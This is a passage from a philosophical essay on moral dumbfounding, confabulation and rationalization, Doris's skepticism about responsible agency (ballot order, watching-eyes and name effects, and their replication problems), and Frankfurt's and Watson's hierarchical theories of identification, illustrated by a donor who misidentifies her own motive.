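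At first 20% of the students said that what the siblings did was OK, and by the end 32% did. The other 68% kept their verdict, and this figure has been used to estimate how many were dumbfounded. It is an upper limit, since some of these students may still have had a reason that the interviewer hadn't answered.

A student who admits she has no reason isn't confabulating. If she confabulated, she did so a few minutes earlier, when she cited inbreeding. She condemned the siblings just as firmly after remembering that they had used contraception, which suggests that inbreeding had never been her reason, or at least not her only one.

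Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* that their disbelief in the story had given students reasons all along. They asked 24 students to rate from 0 to 100 how believable parts of it were. The students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences (20).

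Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students much as Haidt had. Of the 21 who disapproved, 15 at some point chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. Those 15 looked dumbfounded, but all 21 said they couldn't believe the act would have no bad consequences. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most of the students explained that they had felt pressure to drop their reasons, or had thought they were supposed to assume that nobody was harmed. Some had also objected that the siblings could have been harmed. Insisting that no harm occurred doesn't answer that objection, just as getting home safely doesn't excuse driving drunk.

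In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to condemn the siblings. Only 14 of 53 students believed both that the act was harmless and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Ten of those 14 had not condemned the siblings. After an interview, only one of the other four still personally disapproved and left the inconsistency unresolved. The researchers report this as one case in 53, but one in 14 is fairer because their criteria had already ruled out the other 39 students.

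These results don't show that the students condemned the siblings because they expected harm. *Reasons or Rationalisations*, by McHugh, McGann and colleagues, gives the example of two friends, Pat and John. Pat declines to go swimming because it is too much effort. When John then remembers that a surfing competition will make the beach crowded, Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" He accepts the reason, but it isn't why he declined. The students in the third study had likewise judged the siblings four weeks before anyone asked whether they believed the story. Royzman and colleagues accept that people may infer harm from a feeling that something is wrong. They reply that these people still sincerely believe in the harm. This is a good reply to the charge that they have no reasons, but it doesn't help with the accuracy condition, because a belief someone forms after her verdict can't be what led her to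 it.

McHugh and colleagues gave the same story to 110 people, and 20 of them chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason." When the researchers excluded everyone who endorsed a reason based on harm or on moral norms, as Royzman and colleagues had done, 14 people remained and none was dumbfounded. When they excluded only people who had also given that reason in their own words when first explaining their verdict, 52 remained and eight were dumbfounded. The first rule clearly excluded too many people, because 12 of the 22 who saw nothing wrong with the act had also endorsed a reason for condemning it. The second probably excludes too few, since a fear of harm can influence people who don't manage to put it into words.

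Other studies have found similar rates. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), the first published replication, participants admitted to having no reason 17% of the time in interviews and between 16% and 20% of the time on a computer. In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues found dumbfounding in China, India and a group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. People were also dumbfounded by dilemmas that didn't involve taboos. In the Indian sample, the incest story dumbfounded 18% of people, and 26% were dumbfounded when asked whether to push a man off a bridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. In a small Chinese sample, people were about as likely to be dumbfounded by a man who steals a drug to save his wife (19%) as by the incest story (17%). Haidt's team had included the theft in the original experiment because they expected people to reason about it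 calmly.

McHugh and colleagues explain dumbfounding by habit. People learn to treat something as wrong by doing so repeatedly, often without discussing why. They add that a rule someone adopts after careful thought can become automatic in the same way. If so, an instant judgment may sometimes come from earlier reflection that the person has forgotten, and her failure to give a reason when asked doesn't show that she never had one.

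### Arguments for other people to check

The argumentative theory, which the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber proposed in 2011, would explain why people reason at all if they are so bad at correcting their own judgments by reasoning. They think reasoning evolved for discussion, in which people try to persuade others and assess what others tell them. A speaker can save effort by opening with a fairly weak argument and improving it after listeners tell her what is wrong with it. Listeners have to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead them. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy when producing arguments and careful when evaluating arguments for conclusions they disagree with.

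A fair test of this requires people to evaluate their own arguments. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, arranged this with a trick from the choice blindness experiments. Participants solved five logic problems online and explained each answer. They then saw each problem again with an answer and argument from "another participant," and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented each participant's real answer and argument as someone else's. They told participants who had been right that they had given a common wrong answer, and told those who had been wrong that they had given the right one.

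| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 237 | 174 |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed the swap | 53% | 46% |
| Of the rest, rejected their own argument | 56% | 58% |
| – when their original answer was wrong | 66% | 69% |
| – when their original answer was right | 41% | 43% |

The second experiment added a step at the start, in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem. When they were then asked to write an argument for their answer, most kept it, and they were about as likely to keep a wrong answer as a right one. Thinking about their own arguments therefore did almost nothing to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They were better at this when they thought the same arguments came from someone else.

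The figure of more than half is less impressive than it sounds, because participants could reject their own argument just by keeping an answer they believed was theirs, which people tend to do anyway. The share of right answers also rose from 41% to 62% in the first experiment, but careful evaluation isn't needed to explain about half of that rise. Most of these participants had started with a wrong answer, so the trick credited most of them with the right one. If they had kept the new answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, 51% would have ended up right. The real evidence for the theory is that people rejected their bad arguments much more often than their good ones.

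Trouche and colleagues also had to exclude everyone who said they had noticed the trick, and people who had answered correctly were more likely to notice. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises the possibility that some of the remaining participants weren't paying much attention. The remaining participants also rejected about two in five of their own good arguments, so their evaluation was only relatively careful.

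Both theories allow that conversation can correct a judgment, but they differ about how. For Haidt, a listener changes her mind when an argument gives her a new intuition, or simply because a friend disagrees, so she could as easily end up further from the truth. Mercier and Sperber (2019) expect her to judge the argument on its merits. They cite an experiment in which people evaluated equally strong arguments from sources they trusted or distrusted, and the source didn't seem to matter. But the arguments were about logic problems, which have right answers, and people arguing about abortion can't check their answers in the same way.

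Conversation also corrects verdicts better than it corrects people's accounts of their motives. Anyone who has heard the story of Julie and Mark can point out that they used contraception. But a listener usually can't tell whether a fear of inbreeding moved the speaker to condemn them. Someone could therefore reach much better judgments by talking with others, as Doris emphasizes in his own account of agency, and still fail the accuracy condition.

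### Learning from one's own rationalizations

In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) proposes that making up reasons for one's actions can also benefit one's thinking. People do many things from habit, instinct or custom, which may contain useful information that people have never put into words. They can use that information in later reasoning by working out which beliefs and desires would have made an action sensible, and then adopting them.

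Suppose a woman has never eaten a certain berry because her parents never did. When her child asks why, she says that it is poisonous. That was not her motive, since she was following a habit and had no belief about poison. But families often have a good reason for avoiding a berry, so what she now believes may well be true and could protect her child. Cushman describes rationalization as a useful fiction, and here a false account of her motive may give her a useful belief about the berry.

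It works only because the habit contained some information. Doris's voter learns nothing by attributing the vote to the candidate's promise, because the order of names on a ballot doesn't indicate who would govern well. A manager who rationalizes a biased decision may even come to believe something false about the person he rejected. Sarnecka and her co-authors object that rationalization sometimes leads to better decisions by making people's beliefs less accurate. They think its main advantage is social, because people who act consistently with their stated reasons are more predictable and so more attractive as partners.

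In *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*, Stafford doubts that people rationalize as much as Cushman assumes. The choice blindness experiments give this doubt some support, since several participants explained a choice they hadn't made but later said they had noticed the swap. Cushman's proposal also implies that people who rationalize more should make better plans afterwards, and he offered little evidence that they do.

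## Doris's argument from mistaken self-explanation to doubt about agency

Doris's main argument is about what causes people's actions, so it doesn't depend on how often they make up reasons afterwards. Stafford may be right that they do this less than Cushman assumes, but if the order of names on the ballot decided someone's vote, it did so whether she later cites the candidate's promise or admits that she has no idea why she chose him.

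A defeater and a confabulated explanation often occur together, but each can occur without the other.

| | Gives an ill-grounded explanation | Doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A defeater decided the action | The voter who cites the candidate's promise | A voter who says she doesn't know why she chose him |
| No defeater decided the action | P.S., who pointed to a shovel because of the snow scene but talked about a chicken shed | The donut-eater who says he wanted the donut |

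Doris's argument is about the top row of the table, where the real cause wouldn't strike the person as a reason at all.

### From hidden causes to skepticism

Doris makes the argument on behalf of a skeptic about responsible agency. He later tries to answer the skeptic with a theory that doesn't require accurate self-knowledge.

1. If a defeater produced an action, the person did not exercise agency in performing it.
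2. Nobody is justified in attributing agency to her for that action unless they can confidently rule out defeaters.
3. People often can't rule defeaters out.
4. So people are often unjustified in attributing agency to one another.

Doris's skeptic draws the stronger conclusion that attributions of agency are never justified. Either conclusion concerns what people are entitled to believe. It could be true even if everyone exercised agency all the time, because nobody would be in a position to know that they did.

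Doris uses "confidently" in a moral sense. People often reward or punish those they hold responsible, so a mistake can be an injustice. Doris imagines that people praise or blame someone, and credible evidence of a defeater later turns up. They were confident enough only if they would not then be guilty of wrongdoing for having acted on their first judgment. This standard is more reasonable than certainty, which skeptics often demand and hardly any belief could meet.

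If the standard is moral, though, it should vary with what is at stake. A court that sends a man to prison needs to be surer of his agency than a colleague who is briefly annoyed with him. Vargas (2018), in *Reflectivism, Skepticism, and Values*, points out that people could meet the standard fairly easily if blame they are ready to withdraw requires little evidence. Withholding a response can also be unjust. Someone who spends her weekend nursing a sick neighbor deserves thanks, and the neighbor would wrong her by waiting until he had ruled out every odd influence on her decision.

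Doris makes no claim about how often defeaters occur. He says nobody knows, because psychologists observe very little of what people do, and even in experiments they can seldom be sure they have identified every important influence. He thinks nobody is entitled to assume that defeaters are rare either, for the same reason. He suspects that people who assume this are just treating what is counterintuitive as uncommon.

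But if a bare possibility were enough to justify doubt, the argument would also justify doubting almost everything, since nobody can rule out being deceived by an evil demon. Doris replies that his hypothesis is "live," in a sense he takes from another philosopher's work. The relevant experts have examined it, and a substantial number of them judge, on good evidence, that it is about as likely as its competitors, whereas no experts think that about the demon hypothesis.

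In *A Limited Skeptical Threat*, Joshua May (2018) argues that if the skeptic needs only uncertainty, imagination could supply it and the experiments are unnecessary. He also thinks that Doris can reject reflectivism only if we know that people don't act for good reasons, whereas uncertainty would leave us not knowing whether they do. The notion of a live hypothesis partly answers May, because the experiments are what make the possibility worth taking seriously. Doris can also argue against reflectivism indirectly, from his default assumption that healthy adults are responsible for what they do, and that argument works however many actions have defeaters.

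A more serious difficulty is getting from the general hypothesis to a particular action. Many psychologists believe that irrelevant factors regularly influence behavior, but it doesn't follow that any of them would give even odds that such a factor decided whether a certain man repaid his sister. Doris needs only what he calls a "non-trivial" chance in each case, but whether that chance rules out blame depends on how high it is. Vargas concludes that the frequency of defeaters matters after all, which seems right. People can be justified in blaming someone without knowing the exact frequency, but not if defeaters are pervasive.

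### Ballots, eyes and initials

Ballot order is the best supported of the influences Doris uses as examples. He cites 2004 work by Jon Krosnick and colleagues as evidence that being listed first gives a candidate an advantage of several percentage points, and he refers to four later studies of the same question.

Doris's most striking example, the watching eyes effect, has held up less well. Melissa Bateson, Daniel Nettle and Gilbert Roberts reported in 2006 that people in a psychology department paid nearly three times as much into an honesty box for coffee, per liter of milk consumed, when the picture by the payment instructions showed eyes instead of flowers.

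Many later studies used the dictator game, in which a participant receives money and decides how much to give to someone else. When Nettle and colleagues (2013) tried this with 118 people, the eyes made them more likely to give something but didn't increase the average gift. The British Psychological Society describes two meta-analyses that found no effect of such cues on generosity. One combined 26 experiments on how much people gave, and the other combined 27 experiments, with nearly 20,000 participants, on whether they gave anything. The effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.13. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues, in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, also failed to replicate the effect. Two members of that team had earlier concluded from 25 studies that eyes do increase generosity, though only slightly and briefly.

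In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) objects that none of this tests the coffee-room result. People in a laboratory know that an experimenter is watching them, and most of them are already generous, so a picture of eyes can't make them much more generous. He knows of no direct replication of the honesty-box study, successful or not. Field experiments on other behavior, such as donating in a Japanese tavern, have found an effect.

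This is a fair point about what the failed replications show, but other reviews give little reason to expect an effect as large as the original one. *How do eye cues affect behaviors?* (Ruibing Wang and colleagues, 2023) combined 216 results from 91 articles on many kinds of behavior. In studies that counted how many people did something, the average odds ratio was about 1.26, so if 50 people in 100 would pay without the eyes, about 56 would pay with them. The type of experiment made no significant difference, which doesn't support Nettle's view, though it doesn't refute it either. *Do 'watching eyes' influence antisocial behavior?* (Dear, Dutton and Fox, 2019), a meta-analysis of 15 experiments, found that eyes reduced bad behavior.

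Even if the eyes do work, they may not be a defeater. Researchers don't usually ask participants what they were thinking, and in the comments on his blog post *Talking to Our Selves*, Doris acknowledges that researchers have assumed, not shown, that the eyes work unconsciously. One reader suggested that people who skip payment tell themselves they will pay double next time, and that the eyes make this excuse harder to believe. Doris thought this description was apt and might explain why such a subtle cue can have a fairly strong effect. But this explanation weakens the example, because someone who stops believing a bad excuse and then pays because she owes the money has acted for a good reason, which the picture only helped her see. May similarly suggests that the eyes may remind people of reasons for being honest.

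The third example is implicit egotism, a supposed preference for things that resemble one's own name. David Shoemaker, reviewing Doris's book *Talking to Our Selves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, mentions findings that women named Virginia are unusually likely to move to Virginia and that people whose names begin with "Geo" are unusually likely to become geoscientists. Uri Simonsohn challenged this research in 2011, arguing, for example, that changing fashions in baby names may explain better than egotism why so many dentists have names beginning with "Den." He suggested that names might matter when people are nearly indifferent, as when choosing a charity, but not when they are choosing a career. Shoemaker adds that researchers found no sign of the effect in some places where one might expect it. Students whose names begin with A don't get better grades, and baseball players whose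 names begin with K, the symbol for a strikeout, don't strike out more often. Doris admits that not everyone thinks the effect extends beyond the laboratory.

One of the replies to Doris's essay in the National Humanities Center's *Do You Know what You’re Doing?* (2009) argues that even if a woman's name did draw her to Virginia, much of what she did next would still be under her rational control. She would have to find a job and a home, and people don't do those things because of an initial.

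### Can Doris do without these studies?

Doris expects some of his examples to fail, but he writes in the book that he has "plenty of evidence to choose from." Shoemaker, who quotes this line, calls it a barrage argument. Doris also relies on dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful analysis. Psychologists have proposed such theories for attention, memory, learning, moral judgment and much else. Doris calls it "incongruence" when two such processes deliver different results about the same thing, and he notes that even critics of dual-process theories accept that these conflicts occur.

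This reply works if the skeptic needs to show only that defeaters exist. The students in Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair experiment who said "Tide" because they had memorized "ocean-moon" are enough for that. But a large number of studies is reassuring only if they don't share the same weaknesses. If 20 studies each have an even chance of being sound and their flaws are independent, the chance that all 20 are wrong is about one in a million. But if all 20 used small samples and were published because their results were surprising, those shared flaws could explain the whole set of results, and another study of the same kind would hardly help.

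The failures also affect which kinds of defeaters we have reason to fear. Images of watching eyes seemed to make people more honest, people's names seemed to influence their careers, and in Uhlmann and Cohen's work on hiring criteria, fair-minded people seemed to discriminate by sex without realizing it. These findings have shrunk, met serious challenges or failed to replicate. The findings that have held up better mostly concern close votes, brands of detergent and identical stockings. Dual-process theory can't replace the lost evidence, because it implies that automatic and analytic processes can conflict, but not that the automatic ones prevail when a decision is important to someone.

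### How much small influences matter

Suppose a candidate gets 48 of 100 votes when her name is second on the ballot and 51 when it is first, and that being first never loses her a vote. Then three of her 51 votes, or about 6%, depended on the order, and nobody can say which three. If being first can also lose her votes, the number could be higher. For example, if it won her five votes and lost her two, perhaps from people who distrust whoever is at the top, she would still get 51, but the order would have decided seven of the 100 votes.

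Doris doesn't think our ignorance about individual voters weakens his argument, because the skeptic's point is that we can't tell which of them were influenced by the ballot order. Still, in the simpler version of the example, someone who assumed that none of the candidate's 51 supporters voted for her because of the ballot order would be right about 48 of them. That is accurate enough for a casual argument about politics, though perhaps not for punishing anyone.

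Doris uses medical examples to show that small effects can matter. Psychologists conventionally call a correlation of 0.10 small, but he cites correlations of 0.02 between regular aspirin use and a lower risk of heart attack, and 0.08 between smoking and lung cancer within 25 years. If we can say that aspirin saves some lives, he asks, why not say that ballot order undermines some exercises of agency? We should say so, but a small chance of a defeater may not justify giving up praise and blame. A small benefit can justify taking aspirin because it has little downside for many patients, whereas giving up praise and blame would be a great loss.

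Doris admits that in earlier work he criticized personality psychologists for finding only small effects. He replies that an effect should be compared with what a theory leads us to expect. Familiar theories of character predict larger effects of personality than researchers find, whereas familiar theories of agency give us no reason to expect any effect from ballot order.

His other argument is that small influences may add up. Suppose ten independent influences each have a 3% chance of having decided a particular choice. The chance that none of them did is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, so there is a 26% chance that at least one did. With 23 such influences, the chance would be slightly more than half. These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows how many such influences a typical decision involves.

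Influences can also cancel out. The woman choosing between two rental homes in the earlier example preferred Home A by 0.65 to 0.59. Suppose ten irrelevant details of the listings each add 0.01 to the score of one home or the other. If all ten favor Home B, it gains 0.10 and she takes it. But if each detail is equally likely to favor either home, Home B will come out ahead only about 1% of the time and tie about 4% of the time.

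Small defeaters therefore mainly threaten close decisions, and people can often tell whether a decision was close. Morris and colleagues found that people choosing homes knew quite well how much they cared about size or traffic. Someone who knows her own standards, and sees that one home was far better by them, can rule out many small influences without knowing what they were. This method fails when the hidden influence affects the standards themselves. If a manager gives education extra weight because the applicant who has it is a man, he may think the decision was easy.

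Shoemaker draws on Descartes to reach a similar conclusion. Descartes saw that occasional illusions don't justify doubting all our senses, because we can often recognize the conditions that produce them, such as great distance. Shoemaker suggests that a reflectivist could treat defeaters the same way. They tend to occur when people act from habit or don't much care about the outcome, and people can learn to be careful in those conditions. And if he has been looking forward to a beignet all morning, the reason he orders one is clear. This is convincing for the beignet, but people often blame each other for things they did after hesitating between two options, and those decisions are closer to the undecided voter's.

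### Causes that leave reasons in place

The order of the names may explain why the voter chose this candidate over his rival, but it doesn't explain why she was willing to vote for him at all. If she knew he had promised to persecute a minority, her neighbors could blame her for that willingness, even if the order of the names decided her choice.

Vargas develops this into an objection to the premise that a defeater rules out agency. He argues that because actions have many causes, the skeptic would have to show that none of an action's causes was something the person would accept as a sufficient reason for it, not just that one of them was arbitrary. Vargas also rewrites Doris's warning about accumulating influences, replacing the arbitrary influences with rational ones. In his version, for all anyone knows, any number of good reasons may contribute to any decision. The parody counters the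 idea that ignorance by itself supports the skeptic, although someone about to punish a person still needs more than the possibility that the person acted for a reason.

However, Vargas's condition may be too permissive. Suppose Helen, the manager who rejected a woman for lack of experience, would have hired a man with the same record. Lack of experience was among her reasons, and she would call it sufficient. But the applicant's sex made the difference, so something seems to have gone wrong with Helen's judgment.

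May argues that influences on behavior are usually either substantial or arbitrary, but seldom both. Feeling sick from food poisoning might make stealing seem slightly worse, but that isn't what keeps most people from embezzling. Being in a hurry can greatly affect whether someone stops to help a stranger, but most people would accept it as a reason not to stop, at least when the stranger has only dropped some papers.

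The presence of other people is a harder case for May. Doris gives a correlation of −0.38 between the number of onlookers and helping in an emergency, which is large for social psychology. May replies that a bystander can reasonably infer from others' inaction that no help is needed. Some bystanders may reason like that, but Nisbett and Wilson reported that people in these experiments persistently denied that the others had influenced them. If they had made that inference, one would expect more of them to mention it.

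Another objection is that all agency depends on processes nobody is aware of. One of the 28 commentaries on Doris's précis suggests this in its title, *Agency is realized by subpersonal mechanisms too*. Subpersonal mechanisms are the parts and processes that make up a mind, such as those that recognize a face. A nurse who comforts a frightened patient relies on such mechanisms to see his fear, but she would never cite them as her reason for comforting him. If her not citing them made them defeaters, nobody would ever have exercised agency.

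Doris can partly answer this objection. He counts only the causes that belong in a good psychological explanation of what someone did, and he accepts that people can act kindly out of habit, without conscious thought. He also says, in reply to a reader of *Talking to Our Selves*, that he is concerned with "practically relevant" ignorance, which is roughly ignorance of something that would make the person judge or act differently, or try to, if she knew it. The nurse's ignorance of how face recognition works isn't relevant in this sense, because learning about it wouldn't change how she treats her patient.

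This test is a sensible refinement, but it also excludes some of Doris's own examples. An honest person who learned about the picture of eyes would still think she should pay for her coffee, so only a committed freeloader would have been relevantly ignorant. An undecided voter who learned about ballot order might reconsider, or she might decide that either candidate is acceptable and keep her vote.

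### The feeling of being in control

Doris denies that the experience of making a choice can show that someone exercised responsible agency, though appealing to experience is the most natural way to rule out a defeater. Deciding what to have for dinner feels different from digesting it, and a person who has just weighed her options and chosen one may feel certain she knows what moved her. Doris accepts that such experiences are common, and that people can generally tell whether they moved or something else moved them.

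Confabulation matters to Doris's argument because of how it feels to the person doing it. Roberto felt that he had chosen the stockings for their brightness, and P.S. calmly explained the shovel. If people who are wrong about their motives feel the same as people who are right, we can't use the feeling to tell which of them we are listening to. In the simpler ballot example, about 6% of the candidate's votes depended on the order. If all 51 of her voters feel equally sure that they chose her for her policies, then learning that a particular voter feels sure leaves the chance that this voter's choice depended on the order at about 6%. Confabulation therefore helps the skeptic by removing one of the ways in which people thought they could exclude defeaters, even if it doesn't make defeaters any more common.

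Doris adds that people have a motive for feeling in control. They tend to overrate themselves, and he interprets the experience of agency as part of that tendency. In lotteries around the world, computers pick the numbers for only 10% to 20% of the tickets sold. One player said he trusted himself more than the machine. Doris also thinks Ramachandran's paralyzed patient, who said she didn't want to use her arm, was presenting her helplessness as her own decision.

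The lottery example is weak evidence for Doris's claim that people are mistaken about themselves. Players who choose their own numbers may overestimate their influence on the draw, but this is an error about the world, like Sylvia's error about the stockings. A man who plays his daughter's birthday knows why he picked those numbers. The paralyzed patient is a better example because she was wrong about herself, but she had suffered brain damage.

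Experience also has some value as evidence. The participants in Morris and colleagues' studies described their own priorities better than observers who had seen all their choices, so a person's report is some evidence of which considerations she weighed. But it is much weaker evidence against the influence of a cause she never considered.

The wish to feel in control should also distort some reports more than others. It gives people a reason to take credit for their successes, but when they have done something shameful, they would often rather say that they didn't know what they were doing. If a man admits that he meant to humiliate his brother, he probably isn't saying so out of vanity, and his admission deserves more trust than the lottery player's confidence. He could still be wrong, because people also give mistaken explanations when they have nothing to gain from them, as Roberto did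 about the stockings.

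## Endorsing a desire one does not have

A man who admits that he meant to humiliate his brother may wish he had never felt the urge. This attitude matters on hierarchical theories of agency, because they hold that an action is fully someone's own only if it comes from a desire that the person endorses. Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known theory of this kind in a 1971 essay, which Gary Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will* with his own criticism. Neither philosopher assumes that people always know what they want. But if people often misidentify their motives, they may endorse a desire that they don't have.

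### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, so he doesn't want the craving to move him to act. Frankfurt calls the desire that moves someone to act her will. Someone who wants a particular desire to be her will has a second-order volition. Frankfurt thinks that only creatures with second-order volitions are persons. He calls the rest, including animals and small children, "wantons," which don't care which of their desires they act on.

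In Frankfurt's 1971 essay, three addicts have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates it and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. By wanting this, he identifies with that desire and makes it more truly his own. When he takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own made him do it. The wanton addict may have the same two desires but has no preference between them. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. His will isn't free, since he would take the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt thinks he takes it freely and may be responsible for doing so, because he has the will he wants.

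Watson objects that second-order volitions are just more desires. Someone could be a wanton about them too, and adding third-order desires would only postpone the problem. Frankfurt had already argued that a decisive commitment to a desire ends the series of higher-order desires. Watson answers that this is arbitrary unless the commitment is what matters, in which case the theory doesn't need levels of desire.

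Frankfurt's later work relies less on them. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, describes identification as a willing acceptance of one's desires, which may amount to no more than "weary resignation." On his account, people normally accept their desires and disown only those they resist. Frankfurt thinks a father who suddenly feels an urge to kill the son he loves has no reason at all to act on it. Someone is wholehearted when she acts on the desire she wants to act on and has no conflicting desire at a higher level. Holton (2009), in *Identification*, also interprets an earlier essay of Frankfurt's in terms of acceptance, which means a person can identify with a desire without endorsing it.

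On Watson's alternative, people deciding what to do seldom examine their desires. They ask which course of action is most worth pursuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment," as defining a good life, and she acts freely when they determine what she does. Desires can arise without them. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees no value in it. (Doris's own theory of agency also relies on values.)

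### Nora's donation

Suppose Nora gives $500 to a homeless shelter that prints its donors' names in a newsletter. She believes that she wants to help the residents, and she approves of this desire and wants to act on it. In fact she has no such desire. She wants her neighbors to admire her, and she would have given nothing if her name were not printed.

The unwilling addict knows about his craving, whereas Nora feels no conflict. As far as she can tell, she is like the willing addict, acting on the desire she wants to act on. Frankfurt allows that desires can be unconscious, and that people can be wrong about what they want and deceive themselves about their second-order desires. In the 2005 lectures, he describes someone who would like to act from warmth and generosity but acts from harsh envy. That person, however, disapproves of the envy and hasn't been able to stop it from taking control,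 so he presumably knows about it.

Frankfurt states in his 1971 essay that nobody can want a desire to move her to act unless she already has that desire. If so, Nora, who has no desire to help, cannot have a second-order volition to act on one. She only thinks she does, and unless she has some other preference about her motives, she gave the money as a wanton. This is hard to believe of someone who cares so much about her motives. Frankfurt mentions a possible exception in a footnote, in which a man admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves her, without knowing what that is. Nora could similarly want generosity to move her without having any. It seems better to allow this than to call her a wanton, but then people can have second-order volitions about desires they don't have.

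Nora wants to give the shelter money, and that is why she gives it, but she is wrong about the source of this want. Watson points out that a single want can have several sources, as when someone wants to eat because she is hungry, because she needs nourishment or because she enjoys it. Nora endorses wanting to give in order to help, and she is proud of that source. One might reply that she does have the desire she endorses, because she wants to give. Under Frankfurt's theory there is nothing wrong with her endorsement if the desire is described this way, but this description leaves out the source she is proud of.

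Wholeheartedness doesn't solve the problem, since Nora may feel wholehearted only because she hasn't noticed what would trouble her. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, prefers a version of wholeheartedness based on Frankfurt's earlier work, but agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* criticizes Frankfurt for neglecting the role of language and interpretation in people's inner lives. Nora's contentment does depend on her describing herself as generous.

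### When is the donation hers?

The answer depends on which desires Nora has and which of them makes her give. In the second and third rows of the table, she wouldn't mind learning that she wants admiration.

| Nora's motives | Frankfurt | Watson |
|---|---|---|
| She wants to help, and therefore gives | Hers | Hers, if she values helping |
| She wants to help, but gives only for admiration | Not the will she wants, though perhaps hers by default on the later view | Fits her values but doesn't come from them |
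| She has no desire to help and gives for admiration | No second-order volition to help, though perhaps hers by default on the later view | Doesn't express a value of helping, because she has none |
| She gives for admiration and despises people who do that | Not hers | Not hers |

If Nora's desire to help is real but doesn't move her to act, she resembles the unwilling addict, whose desire to abstain also fails to move him. On Frankfurt's later view, the wish for admiration might still count as hers because she hasn't resisted it. But he describes people as consenting to their desires, and it is strange to say that Nora consents to one she hasn't noticed. For Watson, a person acts freely only if whatever determines her judgment about what to do also determines what she does. Nora judges that she should give because the residents need help, but she gives for another reason, so her judgment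 and her action agree only by coincidence.

Watson holds that someone doesn't really have a value if it never inclines her to act in appropriate circumstances. So if Nora never has any inclination to help people, his theory implies that she is wrong about her values as well as her desires. Watson's "non-self-deceptive moment" was supposed to exclude false claims about values, but it excludes only some of them, because people can confabulate without deceiving themselves, as Bortolotti's Roberto did about the stockings. So a calm, sincere person could still list a value she doesn't have.

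When Nora despises giving for show, both theories imply that the donation isn't hers. Frankfurt calls a disowned desire an outlaw, and adds that people who renounce an inclination and struggle conscientiously against it aren't responsible for what it makes them do. Nora isn't struggling, because she doesn't know she has the desire. But Frankfurt also says that people can begin to resist a desire without being aware of it, so perhaps she has repressed her vanity. The donation would then be against her will, although it feels perfectly willing to her.

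But disowning a desire may not be enough to make it alien. The Experimental Philosophy Blog describes a woman, Sandra, whose friends use heroin. She wishes she could get rid of her aversion to the drug and join them. If rejecting a desire makes it alien, then Sandra's aversion isn't part of her true self. Yet one could just as naturally call it the most sensible thing about her. People may be more willing to call Nora's vanity alien because they disapprove of vanity.

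### Can people identify with desires by guessing?

The published debate closest to Nora's problem is about how people know their own attitudes. Matt King and Peter Carruthers, in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012), argue that theories like Frankfurt's and Watson's require people to know their beliefs and desires directly. They think research in cognitive science suggests that people directly know only what they perceive and sense, and have to infer their own desires much as they infer other people's. They advise philosophers to make sure their theories of responsibility could still hold if it turned out that nobody has conscious beliefs or desires.

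Malatesti and Čeč, in *Identification and self-knowledge*, reply that identification doesn't require direct knowledge. Someone has to recognize which of her mental states she doesn't endorse, and how a desire fits with the demands of her other attitudes, for example when two desires give her reasons to do incompatible things. In a summary for the blog Imperfect Cognitions (2019), they argue that interpretation is enough for this, because we can often work out which desires another person identifies with by making sense of her behavior, and we have more evidence about ourselves. Neil Levy similarly argues in *A Role for Consciousness After All* (2012) that it matters whether people are aware of their attitudes, but not how they become aware.

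These are good replies to King and Carruthers, since a correct inference about one's desires can be as useful as direct knowledge. But Nora also interpreted herself, and her interpretation was wrong. Adrian Piper's *The Problem of Rational Final Ends* discusses the beliefs people use to recognize a desire from one occasion to the next, distinguish it from others and rank it. Nora gives a high rank to a desire she doesn't have. If identification depends on such beliefs, it can fail in this way when those beliefs are false.

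According to *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy* in The Philosophers' Magazine, Levy argues in his later book that an attitude reflects a person's real self only if she has checked it against her other attitudes, which she can do only if it is conscious. By this test, Nora's wish for admiration doesn't reflect her real self, because she has never examined it. But she could examine her supposed desire to help, find that it fits everything else she believes about herself, and still not have it.

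James Stacey Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, argues that a version of Frankfurt's theory, on which identifying with a desire means being satisfied with it, fails because it depends on the person's own attitudes toward her desires. He proposes an objective analysis instead. That seems the right direction for cases like Nora's, since her attitudes mislead her, although it makes her own endorsement less important.

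### What the repairs cost

The most obvious repair is to count an action as someone's own only if the desire she endorses moves her to act. Frankfurt's original account already comes close to this, and it sensibly implies that Nora deserves no credit for generosity. But it also means Nora can't tell by reflection whether the donation is hers. She would feel the same whether or not she wanted to help, so Doris's skeptic can ask how anyone knows that she did. Mixed motives are also a problem. If Nora would have given $200 anonymously but gives $500 because of the newsletter, her generosity is effective but accounts for less than half of the money. Someone who adopts this repair has to decide how much of a donation generosity must account for, or accept that it can be partly the donor's own.

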